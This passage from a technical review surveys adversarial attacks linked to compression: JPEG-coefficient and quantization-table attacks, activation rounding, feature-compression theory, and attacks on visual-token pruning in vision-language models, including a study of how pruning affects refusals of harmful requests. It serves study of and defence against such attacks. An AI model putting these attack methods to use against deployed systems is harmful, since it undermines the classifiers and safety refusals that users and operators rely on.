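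The relation also holds well for real networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one to cause an error, where n is the number of pixel values. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived similar results for other kinds of noise. Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, the two were related nearly as they would be in a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this relation, and its boundaries were farther away than the noise level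 predicted.

Applying the method to compression would mean comparing the error rate when noise is added to x with the error rate when noise is added to C(x). If the error rate at σ = 0.1 rose from 1% for x to 5% for C(x), the implied distance would fall from 0.23 to 0.16. The method would avoid the problem of unfinished attacks, since the experimenter has no step size or number of iterations to choose.

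Noise can also provide the kind of upper limit that Proposition 1 was meant to give. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. But the limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the image itself, so any conclusion about C(x) still requires assuming that the boundary is nearly flat.

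A floor is available too, even for a system with JPEG inside it. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the top two classes win shares p_A and p_B of the votes, Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed radius as

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With shares of 99% and 1% at σ = 0.1, the formula again gives 0.23. It holds even when the underlying system is discontinuous, so JPEG's jumps don't invalidate it. However, each decision requires many runs of the network, the guarantee is only statistical, and it applies to the voting system, not the original classifier.

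The existing noise results barely support the idea that compressing afterwards moves boundaries away, as it did in the two-number example. Ford and colleagues ran noisy ImageNet photographs through several published defences, including JPEG compression, and found no improvement in accuracy.

### Unfamiliar artefacts as a rival explanation

Evans and colleagues attribute shrinking margins to the information that compression destroys. A network might also do badly on compressed images simply because few of its training images looked like them.

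Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues (2023), in *Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?*, separated the two causes by retraining. Their network, a vision transformer called Swin-T, classified 81% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly. When they compressed the photographs from about 5.2 bits per pixel to 0.1 with BPG, a more efficient format than JPEG, accuracy fell to 59.5%. Training the network for 30 more epochs (passes through the training set) on images compressed the same way raised accuracy on compressed photographs to 73%. The same amount of extra training on original photographs brought no improvement.

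Retraining recovered 63% of the lost accuracy. Since retraining cannot restore the information that compression removed, at most 8 of the 21.5 points lost were due to missing detail that the network needed. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) likewise reports that fine-tuning on JPEG-compressed images effectively reduces the accuracy loss.

Ford and colleagues report a more extreme case. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs with added noise, and it classified 57% of heavily noisy test photographs correctly. On JPEG copies of the same photographs, its accuracy fell to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. The drop seems to come from the training on noise, because JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of an Inception v3 trained without noise only from 40.3% to 36.6%, averaged over five noise levels.

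Unfamiliarity and shrinking margins can both be real, since a network may well give an unfamiliar picture a smaller margin. Attacking a network trained on compressed images would help show whether destroyed information or unfamiliar artefacts cause the amplification. The amplification should persist if the cause is destroyed information, but most of it should disappear if the cause is unfamiliar artefacts, in which case an operator could remove the weakness by fine-tuning at the quality setting the system uses. Janeiro and colleagues did not attack their retrained networks, and Evans and colleagues describe no training on compressed images for their standard ones. The filtered CIFAR-10 experiment favours unfamiliarity, because training there moved the boundaries away in just the directions that the filter had emptied.

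The effect of JPEG on adversarially trained networks is hard to predict even without an attack. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) found no consensus in earlier work on whether adversarial training helps with ordinary image damage, and reported that it does when the training perturbations are a suitable size. In tests by Ford and colleagues, it helped with blur and noise but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images, from 85% to 55% at the most severe setting.

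## Attacks on the compressed coefficients themselves

Researchers published an attack on the DCT coefficients themselves seven years before Evans and colleagues called attacks on compressed representations "a previously unexplored adversarial setting". The attacks by Evans and colleagues change decoded pixels instead.

### The JPEG attack of 2019

In May 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, introduced what they called the JPEG attack and believed to be new. They were studying whether a network trained to resist one kind of perturbation also resists others, and they wanted a kind unlike the usual pixel changes. The attack limits the change to the coefficients:

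‖J(x) − J(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

Here J(x) is the list of the image's DCT coefficients and x′ is the attacked image. In the fuller account that Kang and colleagues published that August, the attack works as follows:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to luminance and chrominance, and apply the DCT to each block.
2. Start from a random change of at most ε to every coefficient.
3. Quantize the changed coefficients, decode them into pixels and run the classifier.
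4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients, using a smooth stand-in for rounding.
5. Move the coefficients a small step in the harmful direction, pull back any that have strayed more than ε from their original values, and repeat from step 3.

The attack is PGD applied to coefficients instead of pixels. The experiments used targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong class at random and changes the image to make the classifier predict that class.

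Kang and colleagues therefore searched for a perturbation among JPEG coefficients, and measured the budget there, well before Evans and colleagues did. Kang's group did not ask whether compressing an image first makes it easier to attack. Evans and colleagues acknowledge earlier attacks in frequency space but distinguish their own because their compressors discard information. That does not distinguish it from the August 2019 attack, which also quantizes. The 2026 work adds the comparison between compressed and uncompressed copies, and the amplification hypothesis.

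### How strong is a coefficient budget?

A coefficient budget of 0.5 isn't comparable to a pixel budget of 0.5, so Kang and colleagues calibrated the attack against a strong defence. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against the JPEG attack at a different strength, ε. For each ε, they recorded the highest accuracy that any of these networks kept. The smallest ε they considered lowered a trained network's accuracy by at most about 3 points from its normal 87%. The largest reduced accuracy to below 25% or produced pictures that confuse people. They doubled ε repeatedly between these limits, then chose the six values whose accuracies best matched those of the ordinary pixel L∞ attack.

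| Pixel attack, ε in grey levels | Best accuracy of trained networks | JPEG attack, ε | Best accuracy of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 0.0625 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 0.125 | 83.2% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 0.25 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 0.5 | 72.8% |
| 16 | 40.1% | 1 | 34.8% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 2 | 1.1% |

The match is close for weak attacks and loose for strong ones. The code release by Kang, Sun and colleagues, *advex-uar*, adds calibrated versions of the attack that limit the L2 or L1 size of the coefficient change. In a summary of the work, Kang and colleagues recommended the L2 version as one of four attacks to start with when testing a network on unfamiliar perturbations.

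A network's score against an attack is its total accuracy over the six strengths, divided by the total in the table and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that it does as well as networks trained for that attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.8 against the JPEG attack and 2.7 against the pixel L∞ attack. The JPEG accuracies in the table add up to 356, so a score of 1.8 means a total of about 6.4 percentage points over the six strengths. Even the weakest setting, which had little effect on a trained network, must therefore have left the ordinary one with less than 7% accuracy.

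Other ways of improving a network did not raise the JPEG score. All eight networks that Kang and colleagues tested without adversarial training scored 1.8 or 1.9. One had been trained on about a billion images. Another used AugMix, which trains a network on randomly mixed distortions. AugMix raised the average score over six unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but the JPEG score stayed at 1.8.

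### Training against pixel attacks helps unevenly

In the May 2019 experiments, networks trained against pixel L2 attacks did slightly worse than L∞-trained networks against pixel L∞ attacks, but better against every other attack, including the JPEG attack. A 2023 revision of the August paper, in which Kang and colleagues tested newer networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shows how large the difference can be. In this table, the pixel attack has a budget of 4/255 and the JPEG attack has a coefficient budget of 3/255, so the columns do not represent equal budgets.

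| Network | No attack | Pixel PGD | JPEG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% |
| ViT-B/16, L∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% |

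Of the two adversarially trained ResNets, the L2-trained one kept nearly six times as much accuracy under the JPEG attack. This fits the geometry, since the DCT preserves L2 lengths within a plane but not L∞ lengths, and L∞ training covers only changes capped at each pixel. But the norm is not the whole explanation, because the L∞-trained ConvNeXt and ViT resisted the JPEG attack far better than the L∞-trained ResNet, although their training perturbations were capped at half the size.

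The DINOv2 result probably overstates the model's robustness. Plain PGD left this large transformer, trained on unlabelled images, with 15.3% accuracy, but that fell to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues substituted two of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD at the same budget. The JPEG attack relies on the same kind of plain PGD, so the 14.3% may also be high because the attack failed to find adversarial examples.

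The damage comes from optimizing the coefficient changes. On 1,000 test photographs, random changes lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy only from 75.2% to 74.3%, while optimized ones lowered it to zero. The optimized changes carried over poorly to other networks. Across the twelve pairings of four networks, changes made for one network never lowered another's accuracy by more than 13.4 points. Human raters were hardly affected, labelling 93.4% of the attacked pictures correctly, against 95.4% of clean ones.

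An attacker can also choose which frequencies to change. Sielmann (2023), a master's thesis titled *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, set a separate perturbation budget for each colour plane and each frequency, and measured success relative to visible distortion. Changing medium frequencies often worked best, especially when the defender compressed the image afterwards. Coefficient attacks that aimed for high confidence in the wrong answer were more efficient than the leading pixel attacks. Sielmann attributes this partly to being able to change only luminance, where a perturbation does more damage for the same visible change.

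Sielmann then trained a network on several coefficient attacks, each concentrated on a different part of the spectrum, and found that it was also robust to pixel attacks. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, a network trained on a single coefficient L∞ attack did badly against the pixel L∞ attack. The results may differ because Sielmann's training covered the whole spectrum, but the two studies also used different networks and budgets.

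### AdvDrop: rounding as the attack

An attacker who chooses JPEG's rounding steps can mislead a classifier without adding any perturbation. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) changes only the quantization table. Every step in the table starts at 1, where rounding has almost no effect. Each iteration of the attack rounds the coefficients with the current table, decodes them and runs the classifier. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each step and changes that step by 1 in the direction that increases the loss. The budget ε limits how far any step can move from 1.

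Duan and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. With ε = 20, it made the model misclassify 98.55% of them, and in a separate targeted test it produced a chosen wrong class on 97.20%. With ε = 100, the figures were 100% and 99.95%, and the attacked images took 36% less storage on average. PGD makes files larger because its noise is hard to compress.

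The attacker's choice of quantization steps matters far more than how much the rounding discards. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as in JPEG, an AdvDrop budget of 20 keeps every step at about 20 or below. In libjpeg-turbo's luminance table at quality 25, the steps range from 20 to 242. Ordinary JPEG at that quality is therefore at least about as coarse at every frequency, yet Evans and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 14 points.

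"Dropping information" also describes only part of what happens. A coefficient of 11 decodes as 8 with a step of 8, as 14 with a step of 7, and as 20 with a step of 20. By choosing the step, the attacker can weaken or strengthen a pattern, and can optimize for a table whose rounding errors together push the image towards another class. AdvDrop is therefore good evidence that compression loss alone can move an image across a decision boundary. Nobody chose the standard tables to mislead a classifier, though, so it is weak evidence that ordinary compression moves images closer to one.

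The attack suits an intruder who controls the encoder in a camera or edge device. A JPEG file includes its own quantization table, so if the attack uses a single table per colour plane for the whole image, the attacked image could be saved and sent as an ordinary JPEG. Duan and colleagues report that denoising has almost no effect on the attacked images, since a filter that removes added noise cannot restore missing detail.

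Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, point out that AdvDrop leaves visible block edges and struggles to make the classifier confident in a wrong answer. All the attacks in their comparison had a nominal budget of 8/255, but AdvDrop changed pixels by up to 0.07 of the full range (about 18 grey levels) on ImageNet and 0.46 (about 117) on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its images still looked closer to the originals than PGD's did, scoring 0.064 against 0.216 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference. On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop scored worse than PGD, 0.448 against 0.086, probably because each block covers so much of a small image.

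### Adversarial images that survive being saved

Most attacks produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Rounding them can undo an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) therefore constrains the attack to whole-number pixel values.

*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) adds a step after any existing attack. This step replaces each pixel value with one of d nearby whole numbers. With d = 2, it rounds each value up or down. An image with n values then has dⁿ possible versions, and the method looks for the one that is hardest to detect among those that still fool the classifier. A simpler method, *DMS* (2024), uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. It then adjusts the 20% of pixels where a change of one level helps the attack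 most.

JPEG makes the constraint stricter because each coefficient must be a multiple of its quantization step. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, by Bonnet, Furon and Bas, continues this work. A doctoral thesis at IRISA, a French computing laboratory, covers both PNG files and JPEGs with quantized coefficients.

Suppose a coefficient of 3 has a step of 16, so it normally decodes as 0, and an attack raises it to 7. Ordinary rounding returns it to 0 and cancels the attack. Rounding up to 16 keeps the change and adds little error, because it moves the coefficient by 9 instead of 7. If the attack had raised the coefficient only to 4, rounding up would have moved it by 12 instead of 4. Rounding to the farther multiple of the step therefore adds the least error when the coefficient is near the midpoint between two multiples.

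How far an attacker can change the coefficients depends on the quality factor. The figures here assume a common budget, under which no pixel may move more than 8 grey levels from its value in the decoded image, and they ignore clipping and the final rounding of pixels. At quality 90, an attacker can move any one of a block's 64 luminance coefficients by a full quantization step and stay within the budget. At quality 50, this is true of only 24 of them, nearly all at low and middle frequencies. At quality 10, no change to the luminance coefficients stays within the budget, whether to one coefficient or several.

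If the budget is measured in grey levels, an attacker who must deliver a valid JPEG at a fixed quality can make fewer changes as compression gets heavier, and none at very low quality. This works against the amplification that Evans and colleagues report, because their attacker can change decoded pixels by any amount within the budget. The restriction disappears if the budget counts quantization steps instead, because each step changes the picture more as quality falls.

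### Classifiers that read coefficients

A classifier can also take DCT coefficients as input instead of decoded pixels. An attacker would then have to perturb the image before compression or change the coefficients.

None of the studies discussed here compares a classifier that receives compressed coefficients with a pixel classifier at matched budgets, so they do not show which is more robust. Kang and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and Evans and colleagues all attack networks that receive pixels.

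Changing the input format alone cannot make a network safer. Apart from clipping and the rounding of pixels, JPEG decoding is linear. It can be added to a pixel network as a fixed first layer, and the combined network then takes coefficients as input and produces the same outputs as before. For a grey image, L2 distances are also the same in pixels and coefficients, so every image keeps the same L2 robust radius. Any difference in robustness would have to come from a network's design or from what it learns when it trains on coefficients.

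In the most closely related work, *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put a trainable JPEG stage in front of a classifier and train the stage's 128 quantization steps together with the network. The stage decodes the coefficients back to red, green and blue, so the classifier still reads pixels. They report accuracy gains of up to 20.9% on data sets with very similar classes, and better robustness to adversarial attacks.

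The robustness claim needs a test for gradient masking, in which a network looks safe only because its gradients don't help the attacker. Salamah and colleagues replace rounding with a smooth staircase whose sharpness they fix at 5 for CIFAR-100. By their formula, the slope in the middle of a stair is about 0.13 when the step is 1, but about 0.0000002 when the step is 2. If training settles on steps of 2 or more, an ordinary gradient attack would get almost no gradient from many coefficients, even if adversarial examples were close by.

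A matched comparison would involve training a pixel network and a coefficient network on the same compressed photographs, then attacking both with either the same L2 budget in each colour plane or the same set of permitted edits to the JPEG file.

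## Other lossy steps that make models more fragile

JPEG discards information before the classifier runs, but models also discard information while they run, usually to save memory and computing time. Some of these internal steps also make attacks more effective. They always come after the attacker's perturbation, whereas Evans and colleagues compressed the images first and perturbed them afterwards.

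### Rounding inside the network

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Engineers often store activations in only a few bits, so each can take only a few values. Lin and colleagues tested how this affects a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 8 grey levels. They trained the network normally, and again with a penalty that limits how much each layer can enlarge a disturbance.

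| Activation precision | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, FGSM | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The 5-bit row is clearer evidence of amplification than anything in the JPEG experiments. Rounding to 5 bits lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.1 points without an attack and by 9.1 points under FGSM, so lost accuracy on clean images cannot explain the larger drop under attack. The attack budget was also the same for both networks.

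To find the cause, Lin and colleagues took 128 test images and compared the activations A of each clean image with the activations A′ of its attacked copy, just after the first layer:

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Rounding to 3 bits reduced the distance D when the attacker's budget was small and increased it when the budget exceeded 3 grey levels. As with JPEG coefficients, rounding erases a change that stays between two thresholds and enlarges one that just crosses a threshold.

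The crossover at 3 grey levels applies to one layer of one network. Perturbations tend to grow relative to the activations as they pass through a network, so rounding may shrink a perturbation in the first layer but enlarge it in a later layer, once it has grown. A network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can enlarge a perturbation, is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of 28 layers could enlarge a perturbation by 20%, the whole network could enlarge it up to 165 times.

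The penalty counters this growth. It adds to the training loss

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength, 0.001 in the table. This pushes each layer towards preserving lengths, with a Lipschitz constant near 1. With the penalty, every rounded network did slightly better under FGSM than the full-precision one, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The penalty alone accounts for more of the improvement, since it raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%.

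These gains hardly extend to stronger attacks. Under PGD with the same budget of 8, the ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy, and a 1-bit network trained with a stronger penalty kept 4%. The ordinary rounded networks may therefore have lower FGSM accuracy because a single step works better against them, without having a much smaller robust radius. Perturbations made on a separate network, a VGG-16, also did more harm to the ordinary rounded networks, so the effect does not depend on the rounded network's own gradients. The penalized 1-bit network did worse against such transferred attacks than Lin and colleagues suggest. Transferred PGD left it with 50% accuracy, against 64% for the ordinary full-precision network.

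Adversarial training seems to remove the amplification. When Lin and colleagues rounded the activations of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 to 2 bits, its accuracy fell from 83.47% to 78.97% without an attack and from 50.51% to 48.90% under PGD. Of the images each version classified correctly without an attack, the full-precision version still classified 60.5% correctly under PGD, and the rounded version 61.9%.

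### Relying on a few features

A classifier also discards information by design, since it reduces thousands of pixel values to one label. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) argues that this reduction causes classifiers' fragility. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument and names it the feature compression hypothesis.

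Suppose an image x has N pixel values, and the classifier decides using only M features, where M is much smaller than N. In the simplest case the features are Ax, for a matrix A with M rows. To make the classifier treat x as some image t from another class, the attacker doesn't have to turn x into t. A perturbation w is enough if it makes the features match:

A(x + w) = At

The shortest such w is the projection of t − x onto the M directions that A reads. The attacker can leave the image unchanged in every other direction, because the classifier ignores them. If A is random, the projection keeps only a fraction √(M/N) of the length, so

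‖w‖ ≈ √(M/N) · ‖t − x‖

apart from a tolerance that the theorem allows around each example. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten features, √(10/784) is 0.11. The attacker needs to cover only about a ninth of the distance to the other image.

Only a fraction √(M/N) of random noise's length falls in the directions that the classifier uses, so the noise has to be about as long as the whole distance ‖t − x‖ to do harm comparable to that of a deliberate change. The theory therefore explains how a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a tiny deliberate change.

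The size of the effect depends on the assumption that A has independent Gaussian entries, but training does not choose features at random. If one feature pointed exactly along t − x, the projection would keep the full length of that vector, and using only a few features would not help the attacker reach t. Xie and colleagues concede that a linear map may be a poor model of practical systems.

The distance also shrinks only for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. In the same model, the full-dimensional classifier accepts an image as its true class if the image lies within a distance r of a reference example. The compressed classifier ignores distance in the directions it does not use, so it accepts every image the full-dimensional classifier accepts, and more. Pushing an image out of its true class's region therefore takes at least as large a perturbation with feature compression as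 without it.

Yi and colleagues proved a more general result for nonlinear features. If the features are a differentiable function of the image, then for very small perturbations, the worst direction changes them at least √(N/M) times as much as a random direction does on average. This result compares attacks with noise, rather than classifiers that compress with classifiers that don't, so it doesn't show whether compression makes a classifier easier to attack.

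*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020), from the same group, explains the idea through redundancy. An image may contain several independent clues to its class. A network that learns to use only as many as it needs generalizes well, but an attacker then has to alter only those clues. The paper also covers problems where even the best possible classifier is vulnerable, so feature compression cannot be the only source of fragility.

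The latest version of the theory is a two-page abstract by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. They compare neural networks with optimal classifiers and conclude that a network's robustness can be only 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of input values. This matches the projection formula with a single feature. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, 1/√d is about 1/55, and for a 224×224 colour image it is about 1/388. The result does not imply that every network is this fragile.

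Other theories derive the same square root in different ways. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived the same √d gap between random noise and adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers as the one that holds for nearly flat boundaries. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient grows as √d in many standard networks. This sum governs how much an L∞ attack can achieve. The proof does not assume that the networks compress features.

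*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is closer to the compression theory, because its theorem assumes that every layer is much narrower than the one before. In such a network with random weights, following the gradient over a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d flips the output.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested many networks on images of different sizes and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input values grew. They did not determine whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks, so a 1/√d pattern is weak evidence for feature compression in particular.

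### Pruning visual tokens

The strongest evidence that a lossy step helps attackers comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. A language model then processes the tokens with the question. Processing hundreds of tokens per picture is slow, so many systems rank them by importance and drop the lowest-ranked ones. The ranking usually depends on attention, a measure of how strongly one token uses information from another.

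Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, added random noise to pictures and asked two models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL, whether particular objects were present. Noise lowered accuracy more when the model kept fewer tokens. To test whether the noise was damaging the kept tokens or changing which tokens were kept, they gave the model the noisy picture but made it keep the tokens that ranked highest in the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean pictures, so most of the harm came from keeping the wrong tokens.

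A deliberate attack can exploit this by raising the rank of unimportant regions until they displace the important ones. With all tokens present, later layers can shift attention back to the relevant parts of the picture, but after pruning those parts are gone. Zhang and colleagues measure the result with a compression sensitivity gap:

gap = (accuracy kept without pruning) − (accuracy kept with pruning)

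The gap is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack with all tokens, minus the share it keeps with pruned tokens. Each share is measured against accuracy on clean pictures in the same mode, so the gap excludes any accuracy lost on clean pictures through pruning. In one test, LLaVA kept 94.1% of its accuracy under attack with all tokens and 41.1% with a fifth of them, a gap of 53 points. The gap averaged 47.61 points across models, test sets and pruning methods, with attacks limited to changes of 32 grey levels.

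Zhang and colleagues contrast this with 2.36% for "baseline attacks", but that figure covers only random noise. Ordinary gradient attacks, which they computed on the unpruned model, usually did proportionally less damage after pruning. The published accuracies give a negative gap, as defined above, in 16 of the 18 combinations in the main comparison. Pruning therefore barely amplifies noise on average and tends to weaken attacks computed without accounting for it, while the large effect appears when the attacker targets the ranking.

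Two follow-up studies from September 2026, which share five authors, use stricter tests. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that the model answers correctly about the clean picture both with and without token compression. It counts a failure only if the model answers correctly about the attacked picture with all tokens but wrongly with fewer. Unlike the JPEG experiments, this test excludes errors that either compression or the attack would cause on its own.

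By this count, a new attack with a budget of 4 grey levels caused failures in 20.35% of cases on average, across three test sets and four compression methods. The rate rose from 12.04% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when it kept 32. The January attack reached only 3.24% in the same test. That figure isn't comparable with the attack's 47.61% gap, which measures something different, and the January tests used a larger budget and matched the attack to a known pruning setting.

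Li and colleagues also took pictures that failed after compression and swapped 7.5% of the retained tokens for discarded ones, leaving the number of tokens and the attacked picture unchanged. Swaps chosen using the correct answer repaired 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps. This shows that the choice of tokens can itself cause the error, although the method is not a usable defence because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

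A practical defence is to make the ranking more stable. Li and colleagues averaged it over four copies of the picture, three of them shifted by a few pixels. With one compression method, this cut the failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39%. An adaptive attack that optimized over the same four copies raised it to 12.70%.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, limited their attack to only 2 grey levels. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the model used all 576 tokens and by 15.6 points when it used 16. Accuracy on clean pictures was also much lower with 16 tokens, so the proportional loss grew even more, from about 4% to 27%. Yan and colleagues also tested milder compression, chosen to keep at least 80% of the accuracy on clean pictures. They counted only pictures that the model got right without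 an attack, both with all tokens and after compression. Of those that it still got right under attack with all tokens, 22.1% failed after compression.

Pruning can also make a model safer, depending on which tokens it removes. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, removed the visual tokens that matched the accompanying text least well. Qwen-2.5-VL then refused 33.67% of harmful requests, up from 20.38%, averaged over three sets of requests. Removing the best-matched tokens instead made the model much less safe. These requests were attempts to persuade the model to give harmful answers and did not rely on small pixel changes, so the result does not contradict the attacks on token ranking.

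### What could carry over to JPEG

Rounding is the step most like JPEG compression, because JPEG rounds coefficients much as a low-bit network rounds activations. But if an attacker perturbs an image before compression, JPEG rounds the perturbation before the network has enlarged it. Lin and colleagues draw the same contrast between rounding pixel values, which is an effective defence, and rounding activations, which makes networks easier to attack. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, the perturbation never passes through JPEG's rounding, so this mechanism cannot explain their results. It could still matter for a device that feeds JPEGs to a low-bit network, where rounding activations might enlarge both JPEG's own errors and the attacker's perturbation.

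Feature compression happens inside the classifier, whether or not the photograph was ever a JPEG. Saving a photograph at low quality changes the photograph but not which features the network uses, so an attacker can still alter it in the same directions afterwards. JPEG could help that attacker only by moving the photograph closer to another class along those directions. Evans and colleagues have proposed this decision space reduction but not yet demonstrated it.

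By the projection argument, JPEG should even help the defender against an attacker who acts before compression. Suppose compression removed three quarters of the dimensions, and the difference between two classes lay entirely in the remaining quarter. With random features, the shortest perturbation that reaches the other class would be twice as long, because N, the number of dimensions, falls by a factor of four.

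The attacks on token pruning depend on the model keeping a fixed number of tokens. Promoting one token pushes out another, so a small change in rank can remove a whole region of the picture. In baseline JPEG with a fixed quantization table, a change to one coefficient cannot cause the encoder to discard another. PatchSVD does select which layers of each patch to keep, but Evans and colleagues perturbed the images only after that selection.

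## JPEG as a defence and what adaptive attacks leave of it

An adversarial perturbation added to a photograph before compression has to survive JPEG's rounding. From 2016 onwards, researchers tried to use this as a defence by compressing every incoming image before classifying it. The step works with any classifier and takes little computation. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, compressed all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs on a desktop computer in under two minutes. Compression restores much of the lost accuracy if the attacker hasn't planned for it, but almost none if they have.

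### Why recompression can undo an attack

Natural photographs occupy a tiny region of the space of possible pixel grids. Dziugaite and colleagues reasoned that a classifier learns to give sensible outputs only in that region, because training never penalizes its outputs elsewhere. On this view, an adversarial perturbation works by pushing the picture out of the region. Nobody knows how to compute the region, but ImageNet's photographs are all JPEGs, so the set of JPEG images contains them. Saving an attacked picture as a JPEG moves it to a nearby member of that set. If the perturbation points out of the set at right angles, compression should remove it and keep the photograph.

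To test this projection hypothesis, Dziugaite and colleagues attacked the ImageNet validation photographs with FGSM and then saved them as JPEGs at quality 75. The classifier, an early ImageNet network called OverFeat, labelled 58% of the photographs correctly without an attack.

| Budget, in grey levels | Accuracy after FGSM | After FGSM, then JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
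| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The strict form of the hypothesis fails this test. FGSM uses the same pattern of signs at every budget and only scales it, so compression would remove a pattern exactly at right angles to the JPEG images, whatever its size. The results better fit a looser form, in which a fixed share of the pattern survives. With compression, a budget of 5 did about as much damage as a budget of 1 did without it, as if a fifth of the perturbation had survived.

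Rounding explains more concretely why the defence fails at larger budgets. In a grey image, FGSM changes a typical DCT coefficient by about the size of its budget. At quality 75, libjpeg's luminance quantisation steps range from 5 to 61, so a change of 1 is less than half of every step. A change of 5 exceeds half a step at 13 of the 64 frequencies, and a change of 10 does so at 23. These are all low and middle frequencies, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 is most sensitive at the low ones.

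Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled its values among the pixels, and added this noise to the attacked image in place of the real change. At a budget of 1, JPEG raised accuracy from 23% to 48%, while the shuffled noise lowered it to 7%. The arrangement of JPEG's changes therefore matters, as well as their size.

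The shuffling control doesn't prove that the arrangement of JPEG's errors works by cancelling the perturbation. The errors normally follow the detail in a picture and stay small in smooth areas. Shuffling spreads them into areas like clear sky, and that noise alone may lower the network's accuracy. A better control would compress the clean photograph x and add its error, C(x) − x, to the attacked image. That error has a natural arrangement but doesn't depend on the attack. If adding it left accuracy near 23%, cancellation would be the better explanation.

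### Retraining, random qualities and new tables

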